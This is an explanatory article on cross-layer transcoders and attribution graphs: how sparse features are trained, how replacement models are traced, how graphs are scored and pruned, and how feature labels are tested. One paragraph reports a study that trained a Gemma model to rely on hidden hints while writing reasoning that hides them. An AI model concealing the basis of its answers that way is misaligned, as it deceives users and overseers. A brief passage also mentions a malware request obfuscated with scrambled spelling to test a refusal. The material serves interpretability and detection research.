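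Cross-Layer TopK improves on Per-Layer TopK by using more features in layers that are harder to reconstruct. When Per-Layer TopK uses 10 features in every layer, the fraction of variance unexplained is about 5 to 12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last layer. Cross-Layer TopK uses 12 to 14 features in most of layers 10 to 22 and fewer than one, on average, in layer 36. It reconstructs 27 layers better than Per-Layer TopK does and the last nine worse. Layer 3 is easy to reconstruct but still gets 13.8 features, probably because its features can also write to all the later layers.

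JumpReLU does much worse, even though its higher L0 should have helped. Doubling the number of active features lowered the FVU by about 9%. By that trend, Cross-Layer TopK with 452 active features would have an FVU of about 26.3%, or 5.9 points less than JumpReLU. The dead features can account for some of this gap. If we treat them as missing and apply the trend for dictionary size, the expected FVU rises to about 28.5%, which leaves more than half of the gap unexplained.

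The particular JumpReLU recipe may explain some of the rest. The researchers used the quadratic penalty, whereas Anthropic trained its CLTs with the tanh penalty, so the comparison doesn't show that Anthropic's CLTs would have been better with TopK. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues consistently found few dead features in JumpReLU SAEs, so JumpReLU doesn't inevitably leave 41.2% of features dead, although CLTs may be harder to train than SAEs.

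BatchTopK's FVU rises from 26.98% to 29.04% when fixed thresholds replace the shared budget. The thresholds are too high, which cuts L0 from 360 to 289. By the same trend, that drop explains only about 0.8 of the 2.1-point rise in FVU, so the thresholds must also be removing the wrong features.

ByteDance's researchers estimated a separate threshold for each feature by averaging its smallest surviving activation across the batches in which it fired. If a rare feature fires only once in each of those batches, its smallest surviving activation is its only one, so the threshold equals its average activation and roughly half of its later activations will fall below it. Bussmann and colleagues' version uses a single threshold for all features, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* also describes as global. That threshold doesn't have this problem, because every batch contributes to it. The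 large drop may therefore be specific to ByteDance's version.

The trends for dictionary size and budget come from separate runs with Cross-Layer TopK, in which the FVU was proportional to $m^{-0.16}$ for $m$ features per layer and to $k^{-0.13}$ for an average of $k$ active features per layer. If the trend for $k$ held, halving the FVU with a larger budget alone would require about 200 times as many active features, or more than 70,000 per token, which is no longer sparse. This may be an underestimate, because Gao and colleagues found that their own trends for SAEs fitted much better with a minimum error that remains however large the SAE is.

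### Dead features

A feature is dead if it no longer activates on any input. In practice, researchers count a feature as dead if it hasn't activated for a set number of tokens, such as 8.2 million in ByteDance's comparison or 10 million in Gao and colleagues' work. A feature for a very rare concept can look dead by this standard. If it activates once every 20 million tokens on average, it has about a two-in-three chance of not activating in 8.2 million.

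The reconstruction loss updates a feature's weights only through its activations, so a feature that never fires gets no gradient and stays dead. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of an SAE's features died when they did nothing to prevent it. Dead features take up memory and computation, and they leave fewer live features to represent concepts.

Bricken and colleagues periodically gave dead features new weights during training. Gao and colleagues used two other remedies, which reduced the share of dead features to 7% in their SAE with 16 million features. One was to start each encoder vector in the same direction as its decoder vector, so that a feature that fires is useful from the beginning. This makes little sense for a transcoder, whose input and output are different vectors, and Anthropic starts a transcoder's encoder from random values unrelated to the decoder.

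The other remedy, called AuxK, works for both. It trains the most promising dead features to predict the live features' reconstruction error, which gives the dead features a gradient even though they don't contribute to the reconstruction itself. ByteDance's researchers use AuxK in their TopK CLTs, where the dead features predict the remaining errors of all layers at once.

For JumpReLU, Anthropic adds a small penalty on features that don't fire, which pushes them towards their thresholds. It also sets the encoder's constants so that roughly 10,000 features fire on each token at the start of training. ByteDance's JumpReLU run included the small penalty, but its CLTs have no such constants, so it could not set the initial number of firing features in this way. This may be another reason why so many of the run's features died.

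None of these methods guarantees useful features. AuxK helps a feature only after it has died, so *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies a similar loss to features that are merely underused. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data with known concepts, found that more features died at a low L0 even with AuxK. Many of them still fired, but too rarely to count as alive. Training had probably settled on a poor solution, in which case reviving individual features does not fix the underlying problem.

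### How many features should be active?

TopK lets researchers set L0 exactly, but they still have to choose the value, and they usually treat that choice as a matter of preference. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value and that using a different one produces features that mix concepts.

Allowing too few active features can make a feature mix concepts. Suppose concept A is present on every token, concept B is present on half of them, and the two lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1). If only A's feature may be active, the correct decoder vector (1, 0) gives a squared error of 0 without B and 1 with B, for an average of 0.5. The mixed vector (1, 0.5) gives 0.25 in both cases, so training favors a feature that combines A and B. If two features may be active, the correct vectors give no error, and mixing no longer reduces it.

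Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect with artificial data from 50 concepts, of which 11 were present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all of them correctly. At an L0 of 5, every feature was a mixture, but the SAE's squared error was lower than that of the correct directions under the same limit (2.73 versus 4.88). In a smaller test, they started an SAE from the correct directions with an L0 slightly too low, and training moved it away from them. Concepts that appeared together less often than chance also got mixed, with a negative sign.

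An L0 of 18 also made some features mix concepts, but many stayed correct. When L0 began at 20 and fell to 11 during training, the SAE learned the right concepts, but when it began at 2 and rose to 11, many features remained wrong. This supports starting with many active features and gradually reducing the number, which researchers were already doing for other reasons. ByteDance's TopK CLTs start with 3,600 active features and reach 360 after a quarter of training, and Anthropic raises its sparsity penalty gradually from zero.

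For a real language model, nobody knows the true number of concepts per token. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring the average overlap between decoder vectors, since features that share components point in more similar directions. On the artificial data, the overlap was smallest at the correct L0. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200 also did best on a test of how well a few features can be used to identify a known property of the text. That agreement is encouraging, but in one case the minimum was so broad that the measure is better for ruling out low values than for finding the best one. A single L0 also may not suit every feature, since at 750 some features seemed to fire too often and others too rarely.

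With JumpReLU, a wide range of penalty strengths led to an L0 close to 11 on the artificial data, even though no target was set. On Gemma 2 2B, JumpReLU lost less accuracy than BatchTopK when L0 was too high, perhaps because each of its features has its own threshold. An exact budget is convenient, but it prevents training from finding a suitable L0.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested only SAEs, so it is unclear what the right L0 is for a CLT. They think many published SAEs, with an L0 below 100, are too sparse. ByteDance's CLT has 10 active features per layer on average, and Ameisen and colleagues' CLT for the 18-layer model has about five. These numbers aren't directly comparable with 200 for an SAE on the residual stream, because a single MLP layer adds only part of what the stream contains and a CLT's later layers can also use features from earlier ones. If the CLTs' L0 is too low, the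 FVU can't be used to detect it, because mixed features would lower the FVU. For the same reason, Cross-Layer TopK's lower FVU isn't evidence that its features match concepts better.

Raising L0 also has drawbacks. Gao and colleagues found that as L0 increased, features became harder to explain with simple token patterns, even though single features became better at detecting known properties of the text. In a CLT, every additional active feature adds an item to the graph that a person has to read.

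## Running and tracing the replacement model

During training, a CLT takes only the underlying model's activations as input. When researchers replace the MLPs with the CLT, its inputs at later layers also depend on its own outputs at earlier layers.

### Replacing every MLP at once

In the full replacement model, Ameisen and colleagues keep the underlying model's attention heads and normalisation, but add the CLT's prediction of each MLP's output to the residual stream in place of the actual output. The prediction for the first MLP is slightly wrong, so the features in the next layer read a slightly wrong vector, unlike those used in training. This makes the next prediction worse, and the errors compound from layer to layer.

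Small errors in each layer can add up to a large effect on the output. If each of the 17 replaced layers in the 18-layer model had an independent 4% chance of making the answer wrong, the answer would be right only about half the time. Ameisen and colleagues measured a similar rate with their largest CLT for this model, where the most likely next token matched the underlying model's on 50% of the test prompts.

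These prompts were random passages on which the underlying model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. This filter removes tokens that are easy to predict, so the match is probably higher on ordinary text. The match improved as the CLTs got larger, and CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features.

Still, on half of these prompts, tracing the full replacement model would explain an output that the underlying model didn't produce.

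### The local replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues therefore trace a *local replacement model*, which they build separately for each prompt. For the acronym prompt, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", they run the underlying model once and record:

- how much attention each head pays to each token
- the number by which each normalisation step divides
- the difference between each MLP's output and the CLT's prediction, at every layer and token

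The local replacement model substitutes the CLT for the MLPs, keeps the attention weights and normalisation factors fixed at their recorded values, and adds back the recorded differences between the MLP and CLT outputs as constants.

The replacement model's outputs match the underlying model's exactly. Both models start with the same token embeddings, and the first attention layer moves the same information because its weights are fixed. The CLT therefore reads the same input as in the recorded run and makes the same error. If one entry of the MLP's output is 5.0 and the CLT predicts 4.6, adding the stored difference of 0.4 gives 5.0. The next layer then starts from the correct vector, and the same reasoning applies at every layer up to the output "DAG".

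The outputs would match with any CLT, however bad. If no features were active, the prediction would be 0, the stored difference would be 5.0, and the outputs would still match. The match is therefore no evidence that the features compute the answer in the same way as the MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues compare the replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can diverge elsewhere. Testing whether the two models use the same mechanism requires perturbing both and comparing how they respond.

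The local replacement model is easy to analyse because the only nonlinear steps left are the features' own thresholds. Everything between one feature and the next is multiplication by constants and addition.

### Nodes and edges

An *attribution graph* shows these calculations for one prompt. It has four kinds of nodes:

- **Embedding nodes**, one for each token in the prompt.
- **Feature nodes**, one for each active feature at each token. A feature that is active on two tokens has two nodes.
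- **Error nodes**, one for each layer and token, which represent the differences added back to the CLT's predictions.
- **Output nodes**, one for each likely next token. By default, the library by Hanna and colleagues includes the ten most likely tokens, or fewer if those already cover 95% of the probability.

An edge from a feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ shows how much $s$ directly adds to the input of $t$:

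$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\sum_{\ell}e_t\cdot J^{\ell\to t}\,d_s^{\ell}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, $d_s^\ell$ is the decoder vector $s$ uses to write to layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the encoder vector of $t$. The sum covers the layers that $s$ writes to before $t$ reads the residual stream. The matrix $J^{\ell\to t}$ adds up all the routes from where $s$ writes to where $t$ reads, either directly along the residual stream or through attention heads.

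For example, suppose a feature for the word "Digital" has an activation of 3, and a later feature promotes a "D" at the final token. The information has to move between tokens, so every route from the first feature to the second goes through attention. If one head contributes 0.3 to the sum and another contributes 0.1, the edge has a weight of 3 × (0.3 + 0.1) = 1.2.

Researchers can compute all the edges into a feature with one backward pass through the underlying model, holding its nonlinear parts fixed, so they don't have to list the routes. The compute needed to build a graph is therefore proportional to the number of active features.

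The edges into a CLT feature add up exactly to its input before the threshold. If the edges are 1.2 from "Digital", 0.5 from a feature for acronyms and −0.3 from an error node, the input is 1.4. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a researcher can't trace an effect back past one.

### How the model completes "DAG"

Ameisen and colleagues' graph for the acronym has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word activate features that promote its first letter in the right position. Those features in turn activate "say DA_" and "say DAG" features, which raise the score of the token "DAG". The word features also have direct edges to the output, through attention heads alone. Other features respond when the text is in the middle of an acronym and when the acronym already has its "N".

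A step in this account usually stands for several features. Three features are active on "Digital", and each responds to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's initial "D" matters for this prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues combine the three into a *supernode*. Their supernode for promoting the "D" contains six features, and the one for the "A" contains one.

Researchers group features by hand, based on what the features respond to, what they promote and how they are connected. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method worked for all their cases. Their simplified diagrams also leave out parts of the graph that were necessary but uninteresting, and they didn't measure how much of the output the diagrams explain.

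### Indirect influence

An edge shows only a direct effect, but most features in the acronym graph affect "DAG" through other features. To measure the total, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If $A$ now stands for the matrix of these scaled edges, the indirect influence of every node on every other is

$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=(I-A)^{-1}-I$$

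where $I$ is the identity matrix. $A$ covers paths with one step, $A^2$ covers paths with two steps, and so on. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. The series ends after a finite number of terms because effects only run forwards through the layers.

A graph with four nodes is enough to show the calculation. The numbers below are invented, with the scaled edges in brackets.

| From | To the "say D" feature | To the "DAG" output |
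|---|---|---|
| "Digital" token | 3 (0.75) | −2 (0.20) |
| Error node | 1 (0.25) | 2 (0.20) |
| "say D" feature | – | 6 (0.60) |

The "say D" feature has an influence of 0.60 on the output. The token has an influence of 0.20 directly and 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45 through the feature, for a total of 0.65. The error node has an influence of 0.20 directly and 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15 through the feature, for a total of 0.35.

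Influence measures the size of a node's effect on the output, not whether it makes the output more likely. The direct edge from the token lowers the score of "DAG" and the error node's edge raises it, but both edges count equally toward influence.

### Replacement and completeness scores

In the example, the token has an influence of 0.65 and the error node has 0.35. The *replacement score* is the prompt's share of their combined influence, so it is 0.65.

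The *completeness score* averages the share of each node's direct input that doesn't come from error nodes, weighted by the node's influence on the output. The "say D" feature gets 75% of its input from the token and has a weight of 0.60. The output gets 80% of its input from the token and the feature, and has a weight of 1. The completeness score is therefore

$$\frac{0.60\times0.75+1\times0.80}{0.60+1}\approx0.78$$

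The completeness score gives partial credit for incomplete explanations, while the replacement score counts only paths with no error nodes. If the output depends on a single chain of features and every node gets 20% of its input from error nodes, the completeness score is 0.8 regardless of the chain's length. The replacement score falls from 0.8 for one step to 0.64 for two and 0.41 for four.

Papers don't always use these names in the same way. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a version of the score on Neuronpedia for graphs that a person has simplified. This version counts only grouped features, so a score of 0.6 on it means something different from a 0.6 on the whole graph.

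### Pruning

Even for a short prompt, the graph can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues first rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top nodes that together account for 80% of the total influence. They then rank the remaining edges in a similar way and keep those that account for 98%. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

In the four-node example, the influences add up to 1.60. The token and the feature account for 1.25 of this, or 78%, so pruning at 80% would keep them and drop the error node. The pruned graph would then appear to have no errors. Scores for pruned graphs therefore have to include what was removed, and Ameisen and colleagues count pruned nodes as errors.

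They show the effect of the threshold on a second acronym, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG".

| Influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) also keeps 80% of the influence for nodes but only 95% for edges. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* instead removes every edge below a fixed size, which is simpler but can remove a small edge to an important feature and keep a large edge to an unimportant one.

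Pruning and the sparsity penalty both make the graph smaller, and it helps to use both. Lindsey and colleagues compared combinations of the two and estimate that a transcoder should have about five to ten times as many active features as researchers want in the final graph, with pruning removing the rest.

### CLTs against per-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues give example graphs for CLTs and per-layer transcoders, each with 10 million features in total.

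| Measure | Prompt | CLT | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length | A capital-city analogy | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Replacement score | "Examiner interviews are available via" | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness score | "Examiner interviews are available via" | 0.80 | 0.78 |

These figures come from single graphs. Ameisen and colleagues also compared average scores on 260 prompts, and switching from per-layer transcoders to CLTs improved those averages more than any other change they tried. The evidence that CLTs score better is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much better they score.

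The two completeness scores are almost equal, so the large gap in replacement scores probably comes from the number of steps. If each step keeps 80% of the influence free of errors, the score falls to 0.61 after about 2.2 steps; at 78% per step, it falls to 0.37 after about 4. These step counts are close to the path lengths in the table, although those are for a different prompt. This rough calculation suggests that the CLT's main advantage is having fewer steps at which errors can enter.

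The paths are longer partly because the length of the residual stream vector grows from layer to layer in many models, including the 18-layer one. Normalisation divides by that length, so information from early layers fades unless later layers write it again, which can produce chains like the one of Copenhagen features. If the underlying model does rewrite the information in steps, the CLT gets a higher replacement score by leaving those steps out.

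The replacement score also depends on how many features are active. In the comparison on Qwen3-8B-Base, the JumpReLU CLT had the second-highest replacement score despite having the worst reconstruction. *Cross-Layer TopK* attributes this to the JumpReLU CLT having more active features, which give influence more paths that avoid error nodes.

A replacement model can match the underlying model's outputs more closely while its replacement score falls. Lindsey and colleagues inserted skip transcoders into every layer of GPT-2 and trained them further to match the model's next-token probabilities. The KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. The drop in replacement score is small, and they suggest a different balance in the training loss might have avoided it.

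### Findings in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The acronym example comes from the small 18-layer model, but Ameisen and colleagues also used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. On one path, features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates features for sums ending in 5. On the other, features for numbers near 30 and numbers near 59 activate features for sums around 92. Together, these paths lead to 95.

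The features for particular combinations of digits are necessary as an intermediate step because a feature adds up its inputs before applying its threshold. Suppose a feature should fire whenever two digits add up to 5, as in 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The pairs 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four digits, so their inputs have the same combined total as those of the first two pairs. If the feature fires for both pairs that add up to 5, it must also fire for at least one of the pairs that don't.

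A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), covers most of the other findings in Haiku:

- **Planning in poetry.** After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, features for "rabbit" both determined the rhyme and shaped the words that led up to it.
- **Hallucinations.** Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which features for familiar people and topics suppress. If this suppression happens when the model doesn't know the answer, it may make one up.
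- **Refusals.** Features for harmful requests in general receive input from features for many specific kinds of harm.

Researchers found the features and connections with attribution graphs and then tested their main claims by changing features in the underlying model.

Lindsey and colleagues report that several groups reproduced many of these findings on smaller models. For example, when Gemma 2 2B completes "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", features for Texas activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a path from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas. The model seems to use both routes, which would be hard to tell from its answer.

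### Uses in 2026

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* applied the method to five Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights, using per-layer transcoders. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "a" or "an". To choose correctly, a model has to first predict the word after the article, "accountant".

Only the largest model reliably chose "an" when it was correct, and the two smallest always chose "a". In the largest model's graph, features for "accountant" activate features that promote "an". The graphs for the models with 4 and 8 billion weights contained similar features, even though these models often chose the wrong word. When the researchers multiplied these features' activations by five, these models became much more likely to choose "an". The graphs were therefore evidence of a partly developed ability that the models' answers didn't show.

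The Qwen3 models planned ahead less than Claude Haiku did when writing poetry. Rhyme features from the end of the first line influenced the last word of the second, but the models showed little sign of adapting the words in between to suit the rhyme.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* extended the method to Gemma-3-4b-it, a model that processes images as well as text. Experts still had to turn each graph into an explanation by hand.

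Singhal and Kumar, in *Believe it or Not*, used CLTs without tracing individual steps. They trained a small Gemma 3 model to use hidden hints in multiple-choice questions and write plausible reasoning that never mentioned the hints. They then applied the original model's CLTs to the newly trained model and looked for layers where the reconstruction had become worse, since the extra training had probably changed the computation there. Most of the change was in layers 20 to 23.

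The method couldn't distinguish the use of hints from harmless changes in format. The signal specific to hints was only about a tenth of the total change. Singhal and Kumar also report a correlation of 0.971 between the changes for correct and incorrect hints, which they take as proof that the model had learned to conceal hints regardless of their content. But changes in format would occur in both cases and could produce much of this correlation.

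### From one prompt to many

An attribution graph explains one output on one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues compare it to an "execution trace", the record of a single run of a program. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

The weights between features are the same on every prompt, so they could in principle describe the model more generally. Ameisen and colleagues looked at the largest weights for a feature that promotes the names of games, but many of the connected features were unrelated to games. This happens because two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together.

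To filter out these connections, they multiplied the weight $V_{ij}$ from feature $i$ to feature $j$ by a measure of how active $i$ is when $j$ is active:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

TWERA (target-weighted expected residual attribution) uses averages over many tokens and is zero for two features that are never active together. It made the connections of the games feature much easier to interpret, but it gave high scores to some connections with extremely small weights. It also handles suppression badly, because it removes the connection between features $i$ and $j$ if $i$ always prevents $j$ from firing.

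Looking at a narrow task was more effective. When Ameisen and colleagues included only features that were active on addition problems, most connections made sense without this correction. For instance, features that promote numbers ending in 5 received input from features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8.

### Attention, inactive features and errors

Because the attention weights are fixed, an attribution graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. In the acronym graph, "National" has almost no influence on "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph can't show.

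The graph sometimes omits the most important part of the computation. For example, Haiku continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the output, but it doesn't show how the model found that token. The model probably looked for the word that had followed "Aunt" before.

Fixed attention causes the same problem on harder questions. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced its answer, "B", to the letter next to 1945, but not to anything that identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which fixed attention made the graphs "essentially useless". Some later methods also break attention down into features.

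Graphs also leave out inactive features. If one feature would have activated another but a third suppressed it, the suppressed feature has no node, and the graph shows neither connection. This matters for studying hallucinations, because researchers need to explain why the features for being unable to answer did not fire. Ameisen and colleagues worked around this by comparing pairs of prompts, one with a known name such as Michael Jordan and one with an unknown name such as Michael Batkin, and examining features that were active on at least one prompt in each pair. A researcher has to suspect that something is missing before making such a comparison.

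Error nodes are the most visible gap in the graphs. In one test, Haiku refused a request for malware that was written in scrambled spelling and capital letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, probably because the CLT's training data contained little text like this. The graph showed features related to refusal at the start of the answer, but Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace them back to the words that activated them. On other models, error nodes often kept Lindsey and colleagues from tracing the important circuits.

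## Whether single features match single concepts

Interpreting an attribution graph correctly depends on accurate labels for its features. If a feature labelled "Texas" also fires on unrelated text, or fails to fire on some mentions of Texas, a path through it can mislead readers. A feature that matches a concept should fire wherever the concept is present and nowhere else. The usual tests are much better at detecting when a feature fires on unrelated text than when it fails to fire on the concept.

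### Labels from examples

The simplest way to label a feature is to run the model on a lot of text and read the passages where the feature activates most strongly. Ameisen and colleagues also looked at weaker activations and at the tokens each feature promotes. They sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable.

The examples that activate a feature most strongly can give the wrong idea of what it responds to. In a graph for the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one feature fires on Jordan's name but more strongly on the word "synergy". Anyone who read only its top examples would have missed why it was in the graph.

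Ameisen and colleagues checked their labels for arithmetic features by running Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 to see exactly which sums activated each feature. Several of the labels they had written from ordinary text were wrong. For example, they had labeled a feature for adding 6 and 9 as one for sums ending in 5, because of what came next in the text where it fired. Most concepts, such as the different kinds of refusal, can't be checked this way because there is no complete set of cases to test.

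In 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoder features with SAE features in a blind test. They shuffled together 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE trained on the MLP's input, both for layer 15 of Pythia-410M. They judged each feature by the examples that activated it most strongly and only afterwards looked up which network it came from.

| | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
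| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |

These totals are too close to show a difference. If both kinds of feature were equally interpretable, the five failures would still split at least this unevenly by chance more than a third of the time. There was a clearer difference among the interpretable features, where 16 from the SAE seemed to fire on a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 from the transcoder. Transcoder features were therefore more likely to respond to something beyond the token.

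### Letting a language model keep score

People can't read millions of features, so researchers usually have one language model write the labels and a second one test them. The second model gets a label and tries to predict where the feature fires. There are three common versions of this test:

- **Detection:** the model decides whether the feature fires anywhere in a snippet of text.
- **Fuzzing:** the snippet has some tokens highlighted, and the model decides whether the feature really fires on them.
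- **Simulation:** the model predicts the feature's activation on every token, and the score is based on the correlation with the real activations.

Paulo and colleagues used all three in their 2025 comparison of transcoders with SAEs trained on MLP outputs. For each feature, Llama 3.1 70B wrote a label from 40 examples, spread evenly from the weakest activations to the strongest. It then tested the label on 50 snippets where the feature fired and 50 where it didn't, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives the average fuzzing score followed by the average detection score, in percent.

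| Underlying model | Active features | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 74.6 / 70.2 | 85.4 / 78.7 | 86.4 / 80.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 71.8 / 67.2 | 83.7 / 77.5 | 86.9 / 81.1 |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 78.4 / 72.7 | – | 89.5 / 83.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 77.2 / 71.7 | – | 85.7 / 79.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 80.5 / 75.8 | – | 84.6 / 79.6 |

Transcoders also had higher simulation scores than the SAE. On Pythia-160M with 32 active features, the scores were 0.28 for the SAE, 0.46 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the skip transcoder. The advantage is clear on the small models but shrinks to about 4 points on Gemma 2 2B. The transcoders' labels also stayed more accurate on weak activations, which a test using only the strongest examples can't show.

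A label can score well and still be far too broad. Suppose a feature labeled "numbers" fires only on years, and does so in one snippet out of 10,000. If a tenth of all snippets contain a number, the scoring model correctly classifies all 50 active snippets and about 45 of the 50 inactive ones, for a detection score of 95%. But only one in a thousand snippets with a number activates the feature. Ameisen and colleagues say that their interpretations are typically much too coarse to account for exactly when a feature fires.

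They also used two automated measures with a language model as the judge. CLTs again did better than per-layer transcoders, and neurons did much worse than both. To make the neurons sparse, they set every activation below a threshold to zero and tried a range of thresholds. A higher threshold made the neurons easier to interpret but discarded more of what the MLP computes.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found a similar pattern on Gemma 3 4B. It tested how well a judge could tell the examples of different units apart. When the examples came only from the strongest activations, the judge did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features. When they came from the whole range of activations, it did noticeably worse with neurons. In one case, the model's translation of the Russian word for "red" involved three neurons that each had other meanings.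 The transcoder had features that combined two to four neurons and responded only to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider this preliminary evidence that transcoders can separate meanings that neurons mix.

### Random networks also score well

A feature can have an accurate label without representing anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. The random copies have learned nothing about language, so their features should score much lower on a measure of learned concepts.

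In many settings, the scores didn't distinguish trained models from random ones. On Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing scores for the two overlapped. The gap between trained and random models was wider for the smallest models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' result for a one-layer transformer with shuffled weights.

Heap and colleagues also replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with random noise, drawn afresh every time the token appeared. The scores then fell almost to chance, so the scoring method does detect something real, probably structure in the text that passes intact through a network with random weights. Every "dog" enters such a network as the same vector, so an SAE can find a "dog" feature in it, and the label will be correct.

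To measure what the scores missed, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers hold more abstract concepts. In the random models, features kept responding to one token or a few. Heap and colleagues tested only SAEs, but their result makes Dunefsky and colleagues' count of single-token features more informative than the total number of interpretable features, since even a random network can produce single-token features.

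In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and restricted the SAE instead. Some of their SAEs had random decoder vectors that training could change only a little or not at all, and others had random encoder vectors. They report an average interpretability score of 0.87 for these restricted SAEs and 0.90 for ordinary ones. On a test of editing facts in the model, the restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

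This is less serious than it sounds, because interpretability scores depend only on when a feature fires, so a bad decoder vector doesn't lower them directly. Also, the decoder vectors that could change a little had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, but this still allows a similarity of 0.6 with a concept at right angles to the start, which is far from random. Still, a score of 0.90 means little if an SAE can score 0.87 with some of its weights fixed at random.

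### Splitting

To find out whether a feature fires everywhere it should, researchers have to start from the concept and look for its feature. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the transcoder feature and the neuron that best separated text with the phrase from text without it. The results show that a unit can help to detect a concept without representing it. The neurons scored 0.988 on average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But in the text that activated each unit most strongly, the transcoder feature fired on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases and the neuron in almost none.

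Broader concepts often have no feature of their own. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each "say 'during'" feature fired on only some of the prompts, and the features seemed to get less general as the CLT got larger.

This is *feature splitting*, where several narrow features divide up one broad concept. The sparsity penalty encourages it, and also encourages a different problem, where one feature represents a combination of two independent concepts. If each context in which the model outputs "during" has its own feature, only one feature needs to be active at a time, and activating a general "during" feature as well would add to the penalty. A larger dictionary has room for more narrow features. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima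 and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that when an SAE's dictionary doubles in size, only about a third of the features in the larger one represent new concepts.

Splitting can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with one feature for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". Both are easy to label, and the distinction matters for some questions. They measured splitting by training a classifier on a concept's best feature, then on its best two, and so on. If an extra feature raised the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03, they counted the concept as split.

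When a concept is split across several narrow features, researchers can group those features into a supernode in the attribution graph. Ameisen and colleagues want the features in a supernode to promote one another and to push later features in the same direction. A supernode can also include a feature with several meanings, such as the "synergy" feature, if one of those meanings matters for the prompt.

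The researchers who grouped related features into "supernodes" didn't measure how coherent the groups are, and left readers to judge. Grouping takes a lot of work and probably loses information. It also makes prompts hard to compare, because two "during" prompts may activate different features in the same group, and a researcher who has seen only one of the prompts won't know about the others. A smaller cross-layer transcoder (CLT) would have more general features, but it would capture less of the model's computation.

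### Absorption

Feature splitting produces narrow features that still have clear labels. In *feature absorption*, a general feature seems to match its concept but fails to fire in cases where a more specific feature fires instead. This happens when the specific concept occurs only together with the general one. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, so a feature for "short" can fire in place of the feature for "starts with S".

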